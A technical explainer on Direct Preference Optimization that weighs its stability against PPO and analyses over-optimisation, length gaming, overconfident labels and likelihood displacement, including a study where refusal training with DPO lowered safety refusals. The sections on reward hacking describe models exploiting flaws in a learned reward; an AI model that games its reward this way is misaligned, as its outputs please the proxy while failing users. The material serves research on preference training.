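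For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or temperature with which it beat the base 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO matched or exceeded it.

These results made a good case that a much simpler method could compete with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence that DPO is better in general, since the summarisation gap was small and a comparison with PPO depends heavily on how well PPO is tuned.

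### Four premises

The case that DPO avoids both reward hacking and instability needs more than good win rates. It rests on four premises:

1. Over-optimisation comes from searching for responses that a separate, learned scorer overrates.
2. DPO has no such scorer and samples nothing during training, so it cannot search for a scorer's errors.
3. A supervised loss on fixed data lacks PPO's sources of instability.
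4. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is the policy that RLHF aims at, so removing the reward model loses nothing.

Rafailov and colleagues argued for premises 3 and 4 but did not claim the first two. They left open how over-optimisation appears under DPO, and asked whether a slight fall in their dialogue model's win rate late in training was an example of it.

Premise 1 would be false if gold reward rose and then fell during training without a separate scorer. Premise 2 describes DPO correctly, but the conclusion may not follow, because DPO's implicit reward is also a learned score. A DPO run would be a counterexample if it moved probability to unseen responses whose implicit reward is too high, even though training never samples them.

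Premise 4 depends on the assumptions behind the derivation. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that DPO inherits the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single score per response explains people's choices. Standard RLHF makes the same assumption when it fits a reward model, so showing that people violate it would not refute premise 4. A refutation would need a case in which both methods learn from the same comparisons and reach their optimum, but the resulting policies still differ.

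Premise 3 concerns training itself, and DPO runs can test it directly.

### Which of PPO's problems disappear

DPO has no sampling loop, value network, advantages or clipping. That removes four of the six sources of error in PPO and changes the other two.

| Source of error in PPO | In offline DPO |
|---|---|
| Value-function error | Gone, because there is no value network |
| Noisy advantages | Gone, because fixed labels replace advantages |
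| Reused samples | Gone, because the loss does not assume that responses come from the current policy |
| Software mismatch | Gone, because no separate program generates text |
| Small batches | Gradients are still noisy, but every pair has a winner to learn from |
| Reward scale | There are no external rewards, but β still affects the size of updates |

Rafailov and colleagues trace part of PPO's instability to the term that depends only on the prompt. If every response to a prompt scores about 10, a plain policy gradient pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the worst. This doesn't change the optimum, but it makes the updates very noisy. PPO relies on its value network to subtract this shared part. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the shared part cancels exactly.

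Later writers repeat the claim in broad terms. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with improving training stability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "more stable to train than PPO-based RLHF". Of the seven critical PPO settings that the guide lists, four have no counterpart in offline DPO: the clipping range, the target KL divergence, the number of passes over each batch of samples, and the sampling temperature. DPO still requires choosing the other three, which are the KL coefficient, the learning rate and the batch size.

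So premise 3 is correct if it means only that DPO lacks the problems specific to PPO. But Rafailov and colleagues also reported good results with "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters", which suggests that DPO is reliable more generally. Later experiments only partly support this broader claim.

### Repeated runs give similar results

With fixed settings, DPO seems to be quite repeatable. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five ways of training three models, with three random seeds each. On all three models, DPO's results varied less between seeds than those of any other method, including supervised fine-tuning. But the study measured how often a model agreed with Democratic positions, not how good its answers were.

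*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO to improve a 4-billion-parameter model's descriptions of its own internal activations. Across five seeds, the score for capturing the gist rose by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010.

There is very little evidence on how the order of the training data affects DPO. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), four DPO runs with reshuffled data scored between 0.0330 and 0.0340 on a measure of the model's activations. Runs with a fixed order ranged more widely, from 0.0317 to 0.0356. But each run lasted only 29 steps, and similar activations early in training don't guarantee equally good responses at the end.

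### The learning rate and β still matter a great deal

The largest test of DPO's settings shows that a poor choice can make a model worse than it was before DPO. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and β. They used a language model to judge chat responses and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings.

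For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 points, which means the best would beat the worst an estimated 84.5% of the time. DPO improved on the supervised model by only 176 points, and the worst combinations scored below the supervised model.

Developers also cannot rely on validation loss to find good settings. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the combinations from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Choosing the lowest validation loss gave an average rank of 0.62 on chat tests, and for the smallest model it led to the worst combination. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that DPO does not theoretically guarantee a higher expected reward when the loss is lower. A smooth, falling loss curve in DPO is therefore about as uninformative as a rising proxy reward in PPO.

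Good settings also failed to transfer between datasets and model sizes. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the combination that worked best on one preference dataset was the worst of nine on another. The best combination for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter one. Tuning at least takes fairly little compute, because the ranking after about 30% of training predicted the final ranking well, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90.

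Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination with only one seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A gap of 295 points is unlikely to be due to chance, because DPO's results varied little between seeds in the other experiments. They did not train with PPO, so we can't tell from their results whether DPO or PPO is more sensitive.

Training may be less sensitive to hyperparameters on narrower tasks. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest effects of learning rate and β when a small model had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. Each preference pair contrasted a correct label with an incorrect one, so the policy had far fewer ways to go wrong than in open-ended chat.

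### Why β is hard to set

In the RLHF objective, a smaller β lets the optimal policy move further from the reference policy. In a real DPO run, a smaller β can instead keep the trained policy closer to the reference. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it slows training.

Let Δ be the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO loss, before multiplication by β. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient with respect to Δ falls below some small value τ. That gradient has size β · σ(−βΔ), so training stops at

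Δ = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 ).

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start and the policy hardly moves. As β increases past 2τ, Δ rises until β is about 4.6τ, then falls. If τ is 0.0006, which is close to Kruzhilov's estimate for one set of runs, the formula gives Δ as 0 when β is 0.001, about 420 when it is 0.002, 275 when it is 0.01, and 51 when it is 0.1.

The same pattern appeared when Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent, using five seeds per setting. The final KL divergence was 0.83 nats per token at a β of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, but the policy stayed close to the reference policy at much smaller values of β. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which most developers use, partly hide the effect by rescaling gradients, but it reappeared under AdamW when β was very small.

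This also makes loss values misleading. The DPO loss depends only on β times Δ, so a run with a β of 0.1 and a Δ of 10 has the same loss, 0.31, as one with a β of 0.01 and a Δ of 100, even though the second policy has moved much further on that pair. Loss is an unreliable guide even among runs with the same β. When Mahadik and colleagues compared such runs, the correlation between low validation loss and good results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

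### Too many passes, and sudden divergence

A fixed dataset also makes overfitting possible. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) applied DPO to the open model Ministral-8B. Three passes over the data worked best, and a fourth lowered held-out accuracy by only half a percentage point. The learning rate caused more obvious problems. At 5 × 10^−5, the gradients spiked on pairs about refusing to answer, while at a tenth of that rate, three passes were too few for the model to reach a good solution.

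Lanchantin and colleagues report that learning often diverged suddenly when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on mathematics and general instructions. They reduced these failures by increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size plus epsilon. If epsilon is tiny, Adam takes steps of nearly the same size even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. A larger epsilon shrinks those steps. DPO may be especially prone to this problem because its gradients shrink as the policy learns to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones.

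Lanchantin and colleagues' remark covers all their DPO runs, including some that sampled new responses during training, so it doesn't show how often purely offline runs diverge. But they suggest the cause is in the optimiser, which is still needed when the reward model and the sampling loop are removed.

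## Over-optimisation when the reward is implicit in the policy

In a 2024 follow-up to the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues found that answers improve and then get worse as DPO moves a model away from the reference policy. This conflicts with the claim that over-optimisation comes from searching for responses that a separate scorer overrates, since DPO has no separate scorer.

### Win rates rise and then fall

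The study compares three offline losses that differ in how they penalise x, the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

| Loss | Formula | Loss at x = 0 | At x = 1 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(x) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | (x − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

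DPO's loss always falls a little as the gap widens. SLiC's loss stops falling once the gap reaches 1, and IPO's loss rises beyond that point, which pulls larger gaps back to 1.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 human comparisons. They tested three losses at each model size, with seven values of β for each loss, for a total of 63 combinations. Each run started from a supervised model and made one pass over the data. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

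For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Most runs with a loose KL constraint peaked within the first 25% of the pass, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the data is 23,000 comparisons, or about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the timing of the peak is approximate. But no run had repeated its data by then, so repetition can't explain the decline.

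The smallest model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones at the same settings and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest was the least prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results, in which larger policies over-optimised about as much as smaller ones, but larger reward models delayed over-optimisation. In DPO the same network is both the policy and the reward model, so a larger one should help.

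A smaller test with the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons showed the same pattern for DPO and SLiC. The largest model in either test had 6.9 billion parameters, so the tests don't show how much over-optimisation remains in much larger models.

### How closely this matches over-optimisation under PPO

Gao and colleagues' PPO curve, d(a − b·ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, also fits the DPO results when the win rate replaces the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The data are good evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show that DPO follows PPO's curve in particular.

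A win rate is also a weaker measure than the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, the same gold model labelled the comparisons and judged the results. Here, people labelled the comparisons and GPT-4 judged the summaries, so part of the fall might come from differences between GPT-4's judgments and the labellers'. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The evidence is convincing because many runs show the same pattern.

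Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether the implicit reward's accuracy, meaning how often it ranks a held-out pair the way people did, predicts summary quality. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size. The loss did not predict the win rate any better, and Mahadik and colleagues later found much the same for validation loss.

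As with a separate reward model, a likely reason is that the held-out pairs don't contain the kinds of summary the policy now writes.

### Many policies have the same loss

For a pair of compared responses, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a policy gives response A 60% of the time, B 30% of the time and anything else 10% of the time. If A falls to 6% and B to 3%, the ratio is still 2 and the loss is unchanged. Other responses now make up 91% of the output, and the loss for this pair is the same even if they are gibberish.

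Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three responses to one prompt. One person prefers y1 to y2, another prefers y2 to y1, and nobody has judged y3. If the reference policy gives y1 and y2 equal probability, the total loss is −log σ(x) − log σ(−x), where x = 0 when the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The loss has its minimum of 1.39 at x = 0, so every such policy reaches it. One gives the three responses probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0). Another gives them (0, 0, 1), so it always produces the response that nobody has judged. Strictly, the second is a limit, because the log of zero is undefined, but (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) has exactly the same loss.

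They extend this to larger datasets by treating each comparison as one equation about the log ratios of two responses. There are vastly more possible responses than comparisons, so the equations can't determine the policy. Under mild conditions, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while assigning probability to responses outside the data. The conflicting labels in the example ensure that a minimum exists. Without them, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios widens, but the probability of y3 is just as unconstrained.

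This shows that the loss permits bad policies, but not that training leads to them. A real network uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every response, so training on one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. The network's structure, its starting point and the optimiser therefore help determine which of the many solutions a training run approaches.

Even in a very simple model, DPO can temporarily raise the probability of a response that is not in the preference data. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, as language models do for tokens. It starts by giving the preferred response 1% of the time, the rejected one 90% and a third response, which is not in the data, 9%. DPO raises the first score, lowers the second by the same amount and leaves the third alone. Once both scores have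 moved by 2, the preferred response is at 26%, the rejected one at 43% and the third at about 32%. The third response's probability has more than tripled only because the rejected response's probability fell so much. Further training reverses this increase as the preferred response becomes dominant.

In a slightly more realistic test, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, with three choices at each step, as a stand-in for writing a response token by token. They trained it on three example paths, then on a single comparison between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths that were in neither dataset, mostly to a few of them. DPO's results were noisy and varied between runs, as one would expect if many solutions fit the data equally well. But one comparison is extremely little data, so the amount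 of probability that moved is weak evidence of how much would move in a language model trained on 92,000 comparisons.

### Unseen text can matter without sampling

Premise 2 points out that DPO never samples responses, so it can't search for a scorer's errors. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the loss still depends on the model's estimates for unseen text. If each token is a separate action, its value includes the value of whatever might follow it. That in turn depends on the possible next tokens, including those that never appear there in the data. The value of continuing from a given point is

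β · log( average of e^(v/β) ),

where v is the value of each possible next token and the average uses the reference policy's probabilities.

Suppose there are ten equally likely next tokens, all with a true value of 0, but the model assigns a value of 1 to one unseen token. The estimated value of continuing is then 0.16 when β is 1 and 0.77 when β is 0.1. As β shrinks further, the estimate approaches 1, the value assigned to the overrated token.

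Reinforcement learning from fixed data has long had this problem, known as *bootstrapping* from unseen actions. It could explain why DPO runs with a small β deteriorate more and why an implicit reward can fit the comparisons well even when the policy writes poor summaries. But Rafailov and colleagues offer this as an interpretation, and their language model experiments don't isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

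### Every PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss

Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO finds by optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss. They assume that PPO perfectly optimises the KL-regularised objective and that the reward model has the lowest possible loss on the comparisons.

The proof reuses the DPO derivation. For a reward model with the lowest possible loss, the optimal policy's implicit reward differs from the model's score only by a constant for each prompt. This constant cancels in the loss, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, because its implicit reward would then be a reward model with a loss below that minimum.

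If a reward model fits the data but badly overrates some unseen response, the policy that exploits this error is also a solution for DPO. This is strong evidence that removing the reward model does not rule out bad solutions.

Xu and colleagues also claim that the reverse is false, so that DPO has additional solutions that PPO can never reach. Their example again has three responses and contains a single comparison, in which y1 beats y2:

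| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for y1 and y2, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is at its minimum of zero whenever b is zero, regardless of the probability of y3. PPO can't produce y3, because the reference policy assigns it zero probability.

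The example relies on the reference policy giving y3 zero probability. A language model's softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response has a positive probability. Suppose the reference policy instead gives y3 a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly. At a β of 0.1, the implicit reward of y3 in the bad policy is only 0.84 higher than that of y1. A reward model that overrated y3 by this much would lead PPO to the same bad policy, and the data does not rule out such a reward model. That error would not be extreme, since a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.84 corresponds to a predicted win rate of 70%.

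*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policies whenever the reward model's loss has a minimum. The claim that DPO has extra solutions is therefore unsupported when the reference policy is a softmax. Both methods have the same bad solutions, and the practical question is how often each one ends up near them.

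A simulation by Xu and colleagues gives limited evidence on this. It has eight prompts and eight possible responses, with one best response per prompt, and the comparisons cover only some of the prompt-response pairs. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks. DPO raised the probability of some unseen responses above their reference probability, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO gave them low probabilities and learned the best policy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the explicit KL penalty, which PPO computes on responses the policy samples.

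The simulation shows that DPO can do worse than PPO even when the learned reward has similar errors. But its inputs don't show which prompts are similar, whereas a language model can use such similarities to judge unseen responses. The simulation is also a single small example, so it doesn't show how often the difference matters.

### Labels that look certain

DPO can also go wrong on the responses that people did compare. The Bradley-Terry model turns a preference into a reward gap of log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. As p approaches 100%, the gap grows without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if everyone prefers one response, the optimal policy never gives the other, no matter how large the weight β on the KL penalty is.

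People rarely agree unanimously on which response is better, but a small sample of annotators often will. If 80% of people prefer response A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and with only one annotator per pair, the label always looks unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO as a remedy. It maximises the chance that people prefer the policy's response, minus the KL penalty, without first converting that chance into a Bradley-Terry reward. A chance can't exceed 1, so the benefit of widening the gap is limited. In practice, the loss pushes the gap between the two log ratios for each labelled pair towards 1/(2β), whether the gap is above or below that value.

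The following table gives the gap in log ratios that each method aims for when many people have judged a single pair.

| Share preferring the first response | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | 5.0 | 0.50 |

A larger β shrinks DPO's target for any preference short of unanimity, but it can't make the last row finite.

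Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses, A, B and C, comparing each pair once. A beat B and C, and B beat C. Over 18,000 training steps and ten seeds, DPO ended up always giving A, whatever the value of β. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. DPO's optimum also gives zero probability to any response that has lost all its comparisons. This is common because most responses in a large dataset appear only once or twice.

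RLHF uses the same Bradley-Terry model, so it could have the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in RLHF because developers regularise reward models and stop training them early, which keeps the scores finite. The policy is then trained on a moderate reward, and β limits its movement as intended. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise or stop early. Stopping DPO itself early also keeps the gaps finite, but then the length of training limits the policy's movement as much as β does. This may partly explain why DPO runs peak so early.

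In Rafailov and colleagues' Pythia experiments, IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC and reached lower KL divergences at the same β. That supports the theory, although the values of β aren't directly comparable. At the same β, DPO keeps widening the gap past the point where IPO stops. Rafailov and colleagues also set IPO's target to 1/β rather than 1/(2β), so a β of 0.1 in their runs equals 0.05 in the table above.

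A fixed target, however, may be too small to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one if the reference policy strongly favours the rejected one, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves. Suppose the rejected response starts out 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, a log ratio of 6.9. With a target of 5, a policy with zero IPO loss still produces the rejected response about seven times as often.

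IPO handles overconfident labels well, but it does not determine what happens to responses missing from the data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses but not how far either probability moves from its reference value. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution only if the data cover the same responses as the reference policy. If one of three responses is missing, for example, infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

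### Longer answers under DPO

Length is the clearest case of DPO exaggerating a pattern in its data, as PPO did in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human comparisons. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens, compared with 75.7 for rejected ones, in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 compared with 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than nearly anything in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers.

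*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO favours longer responses if the preferred responses are usually longer, because it makes preferred responses more likely. Log-probabilities also add up over tokens, so if training raises every token's log-probability by 0.05, a 100-token response gains 5 and a 200-token one gains 10. SimPO, another offline loss, avoids this second effect by using the average log-probability per token.

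Park and colleagues instead subtract a length penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat the DPO derivation. This changes the loss only by adding α times the difference in length to the gap in implicit rewards. If α is 0.01 and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, the added term is 1. Length then accounts for part of the preference in the loss, and the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

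The length penalty kept answers much closer to the supervised model's length. At the same β, it made no statistically significant difference to the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer answers. Raising β to 0.5 also shortened answers, but at about the same length, models with a smaller β and a length penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

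Later results on length penalties are mixed. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), Park and colleagues' loss shortened answers by only about 6% when DPO training alternated with collecting new comparisons. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) keeps the DPO loss unchanged, removes the influence of length from the preference labels, and reports better win rates and length control than DPO with a length penalty.

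Rafailov and colleagues found that controlling length did not stop over-optimisation in their 2.8-billion-parameter runs. With the length penalty, win rates still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. They also found that response length explained more of the variation in the implicit reward in smaller models and in runs with a tighter KL constraint. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight constraint relies on simple features first. But quality declined most in runs with a loose constraint, where length explained less, so other errors must contribute to the decline.

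### Reward hacking or overfitting

DPO's failure resembles reward hacking. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats the implicit reward as a proxy reward, because a DPO policy is always the KL-regularised optimum of its own implicit reward. If the implicit reward is too high for long answers, the policy must give too many of them. By definition, the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses also equals β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, the KL divergence rose almost continuously while the win rate fell. A proxy reward therefore rose as quality declined, which is the definition of over-optimisation.

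However, that match is partly automatic, because the average implicit reward rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference policy, whether or not its responses improve. PPO trains the policy against a fixed reward model, whereas each DPO update changes the policy and the implicit reward together, so DPO has no fixed scorer whose errors the policy could gradually learn to exploit.

The other reading is that DPO overfits a finite set of labels. DPO is a supervised method, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show how it can treat one person's choice as a certainty. On this view, the policy gives poor answers because it fits the comparisons too closely, not because it exploits anything.

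Ordinary overfitting does not explain the experiments well, though. It usually gets worse with repeated passes and larger models, whereas win rates in Rafailov and colleagues' runs peaked within a quarter of one pass and the smallest model did worst. Each Reddit post has several summaries, so a summary could appear in more than one pair, and that kind of repetition made InstructGPT's reward models overfit within a single pass. But such overfitting should lower accuracy on held-out comparisons, and held-out accuracy did not track the win rate.

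The best explanation is probably extremal Goodhart. The implicit reward is roughly right for the responses in the data but can be badly wrong for others, and training moves the policy towards those others. PPO runs into the same weakness through search, while DPO does so through the way the network generalises from the comparisons. Length gaming is reward hacking in the ordinary sense if the extra text raises the implicit reward without improving the answer. The wider decline in win rates is over-optimisation, and overconfident labels probably make it worse.

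Over-optimisation can occur without a separate scorer, so Premise 1 is false. Premise 2 correctly describes how DPO trains, but it doesn't follow that DPO is safe from errors in a learned reward. Developers who use DPO still need to judge fresh samples from the model during training, because they can't tell from the loss or the accuracy on held-out pairs when quality has peaked.

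## Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO training can lower the preference loss while also lowering the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes it as DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses to zero.

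The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two responses' log ratios to the reference policy. With β at 0.1, these three outcomes for one pair have the same loss:

| Log ratio of preferred response | Log ratio of rejected response | Change in preferred response's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | 7.4 times as likely | 0.513 |
| 0 | −4 | None | 0.513 |
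| −2 | −6 | Falls by 86% | 0.513 |

In the last row, both responses have lost probability, but the rejected one has lost more, so the gap is still 4. IPO and SLiC also depend only on this gap, so they allow the preferred response to become less likely too.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so if both responses in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse.

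The first experiments used single-token answers because it is hard to track every alternative to a long response. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. The model was fine-tuned on a preferred token, such as "No", and then trained with DPO on just one prompt to favor that token over a rejected one, such as "Never". The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

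| Model | Preferred, rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

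How far a preferred response's probability falls is a poor measure of the harm. Llama's probability of answering "Yes" fell almost to zero, but only because the model switched to variants with different capitalization or spacing. The probability of "Sure" fell less, but some of the lost probability went to "No" and "Never".

Earlier papers attributed the drop in preferred responses' likelihood to limited model capacity, training on many examples or tokens, or supervised fine-tuning before DPO. None of these conditions is necessary, because the drop also occurred here with a single prompt and one-token answers, and in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

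### How similar responses cause it

To choose the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden vector*. It also stores a vector for every token. The dot product of the hidden vector and a token's vector is that token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For single-token responses, DPO pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

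Suppose the vectors for "No" and "Never" differ in only one number, which is −1 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "Yes" has +1 in that position. Subtracting gives +2, so DPO increases the matching number in the hidden vector. An increase of 2 has these effects:

| Token | Its number | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | −2 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | −3 | −6 | 10% | 0.05% |
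| Yes | +1 | +2 | 5% | 76% |

"No" is now far more likely than "Never", in line with the label, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.513. But the model usually answers "Yes". The two negative answers share most of their features, so subtracting the "Never" vector from the "No" vector leaves mainly the direction away from "Never", which also points towards "Yes". In a real run, DPO also adjusts the token vectors, which helps the preferred token and can offset some of this effect.

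For longer responses, Razin and colleagues show that the hidden vectors matter too. They add up the hidden vectors at every token of the preferred response to get a total, W, and do the same for the rejected response to get L. Their *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score is

CHES = W · L − W · W.

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. When L points the same way as W, the score is negative if L is half as long as W and positive if L is longer than W. Because W and L are totals, a long rejected response tends to make L longer and the score higher. Razin and colleagues remove this effect by using averages instead when they filter data.

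The derivation treats hidden vectors as freely adjustable and describes only the immediate effect of an update, so it needed an experimental check. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two preference datasets by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On the UltraFeedback dataset, training on a higher-scoring group always led to a larger fall in the likelihood of preferred responses, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made preferred responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a simpler measure of similarity, did not predict the falls.

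Training on one pair also affects responses in other pairs. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely, along with another response with a similar meaning. After one step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses became less likely. The paper attributes this decrease partly to similarities in meaning, which let an update for one response change the probability of others.

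A short training run may end before the preferred response starts to become less likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which the preferred response's log-probability rose slowly at first and later declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They used DPO to train two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The researchers labeled refusals as preferred over responses that complied, and used a small reward model to break ties.

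Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. These pairs resemble "No" against "Never", and training on them had a similar result. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The models complied with some requests that they had originally refused in both responses.

This is strong evidence that displacement can do harm, because the training aimed only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the fall. The tie-breaking reward model probably didn't cause it either, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. But the dataset was unusually bad for this purpose, because most of the pairs contained almost no information about whether to refuse. Razin and colleagues don't claim that harmful displacement is universal, and they note that DPO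 has often improved general instruction-following, where displacement may usually be benign.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in refusals. The filter mostly selected pairs with one refusal and one harmful response, although it did not use labels for either. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a variety of models also prevented the fall.

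### Why some fall is expected

Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before running DPO. Rafailov and colleagues, in their study of over-optimisation, repeat an argument from earlier work that preferred responses should become less likely on average during DPO after this fine-tuning.

After this fine-tuning, the preferred responses are roughly a sample of what the reference policy writes. Their average log ratio is therefore approximately

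average of log( π / π_ref ) over responses from π_ref = −D(π_ref ‖ π).

The average log ratio is minus the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, often called the *forward KL divergence*. It therefore starts at zero and has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. The average implicit reward is β times this number, so it falls too.

The average log-probability of preferred responses can fall even when the policy improves. Suppose the reference policy gives ten acceptable answers 10% of the time each. After training, it gives each of the five best answers 19% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Its answers are better on average, but the average log ratio over the ten is −0.83.

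In their Pythia summarisation runs, Rafailov and colleagues found that as the average implicit reward of held-out preferred responses fell, the win rate first rose and then declined. They conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement. The results support the first claim better than the second, because longer training and a smaller β both move the policy further from the reference policy, which could change both the likelihood and the win rate without one causing the other.

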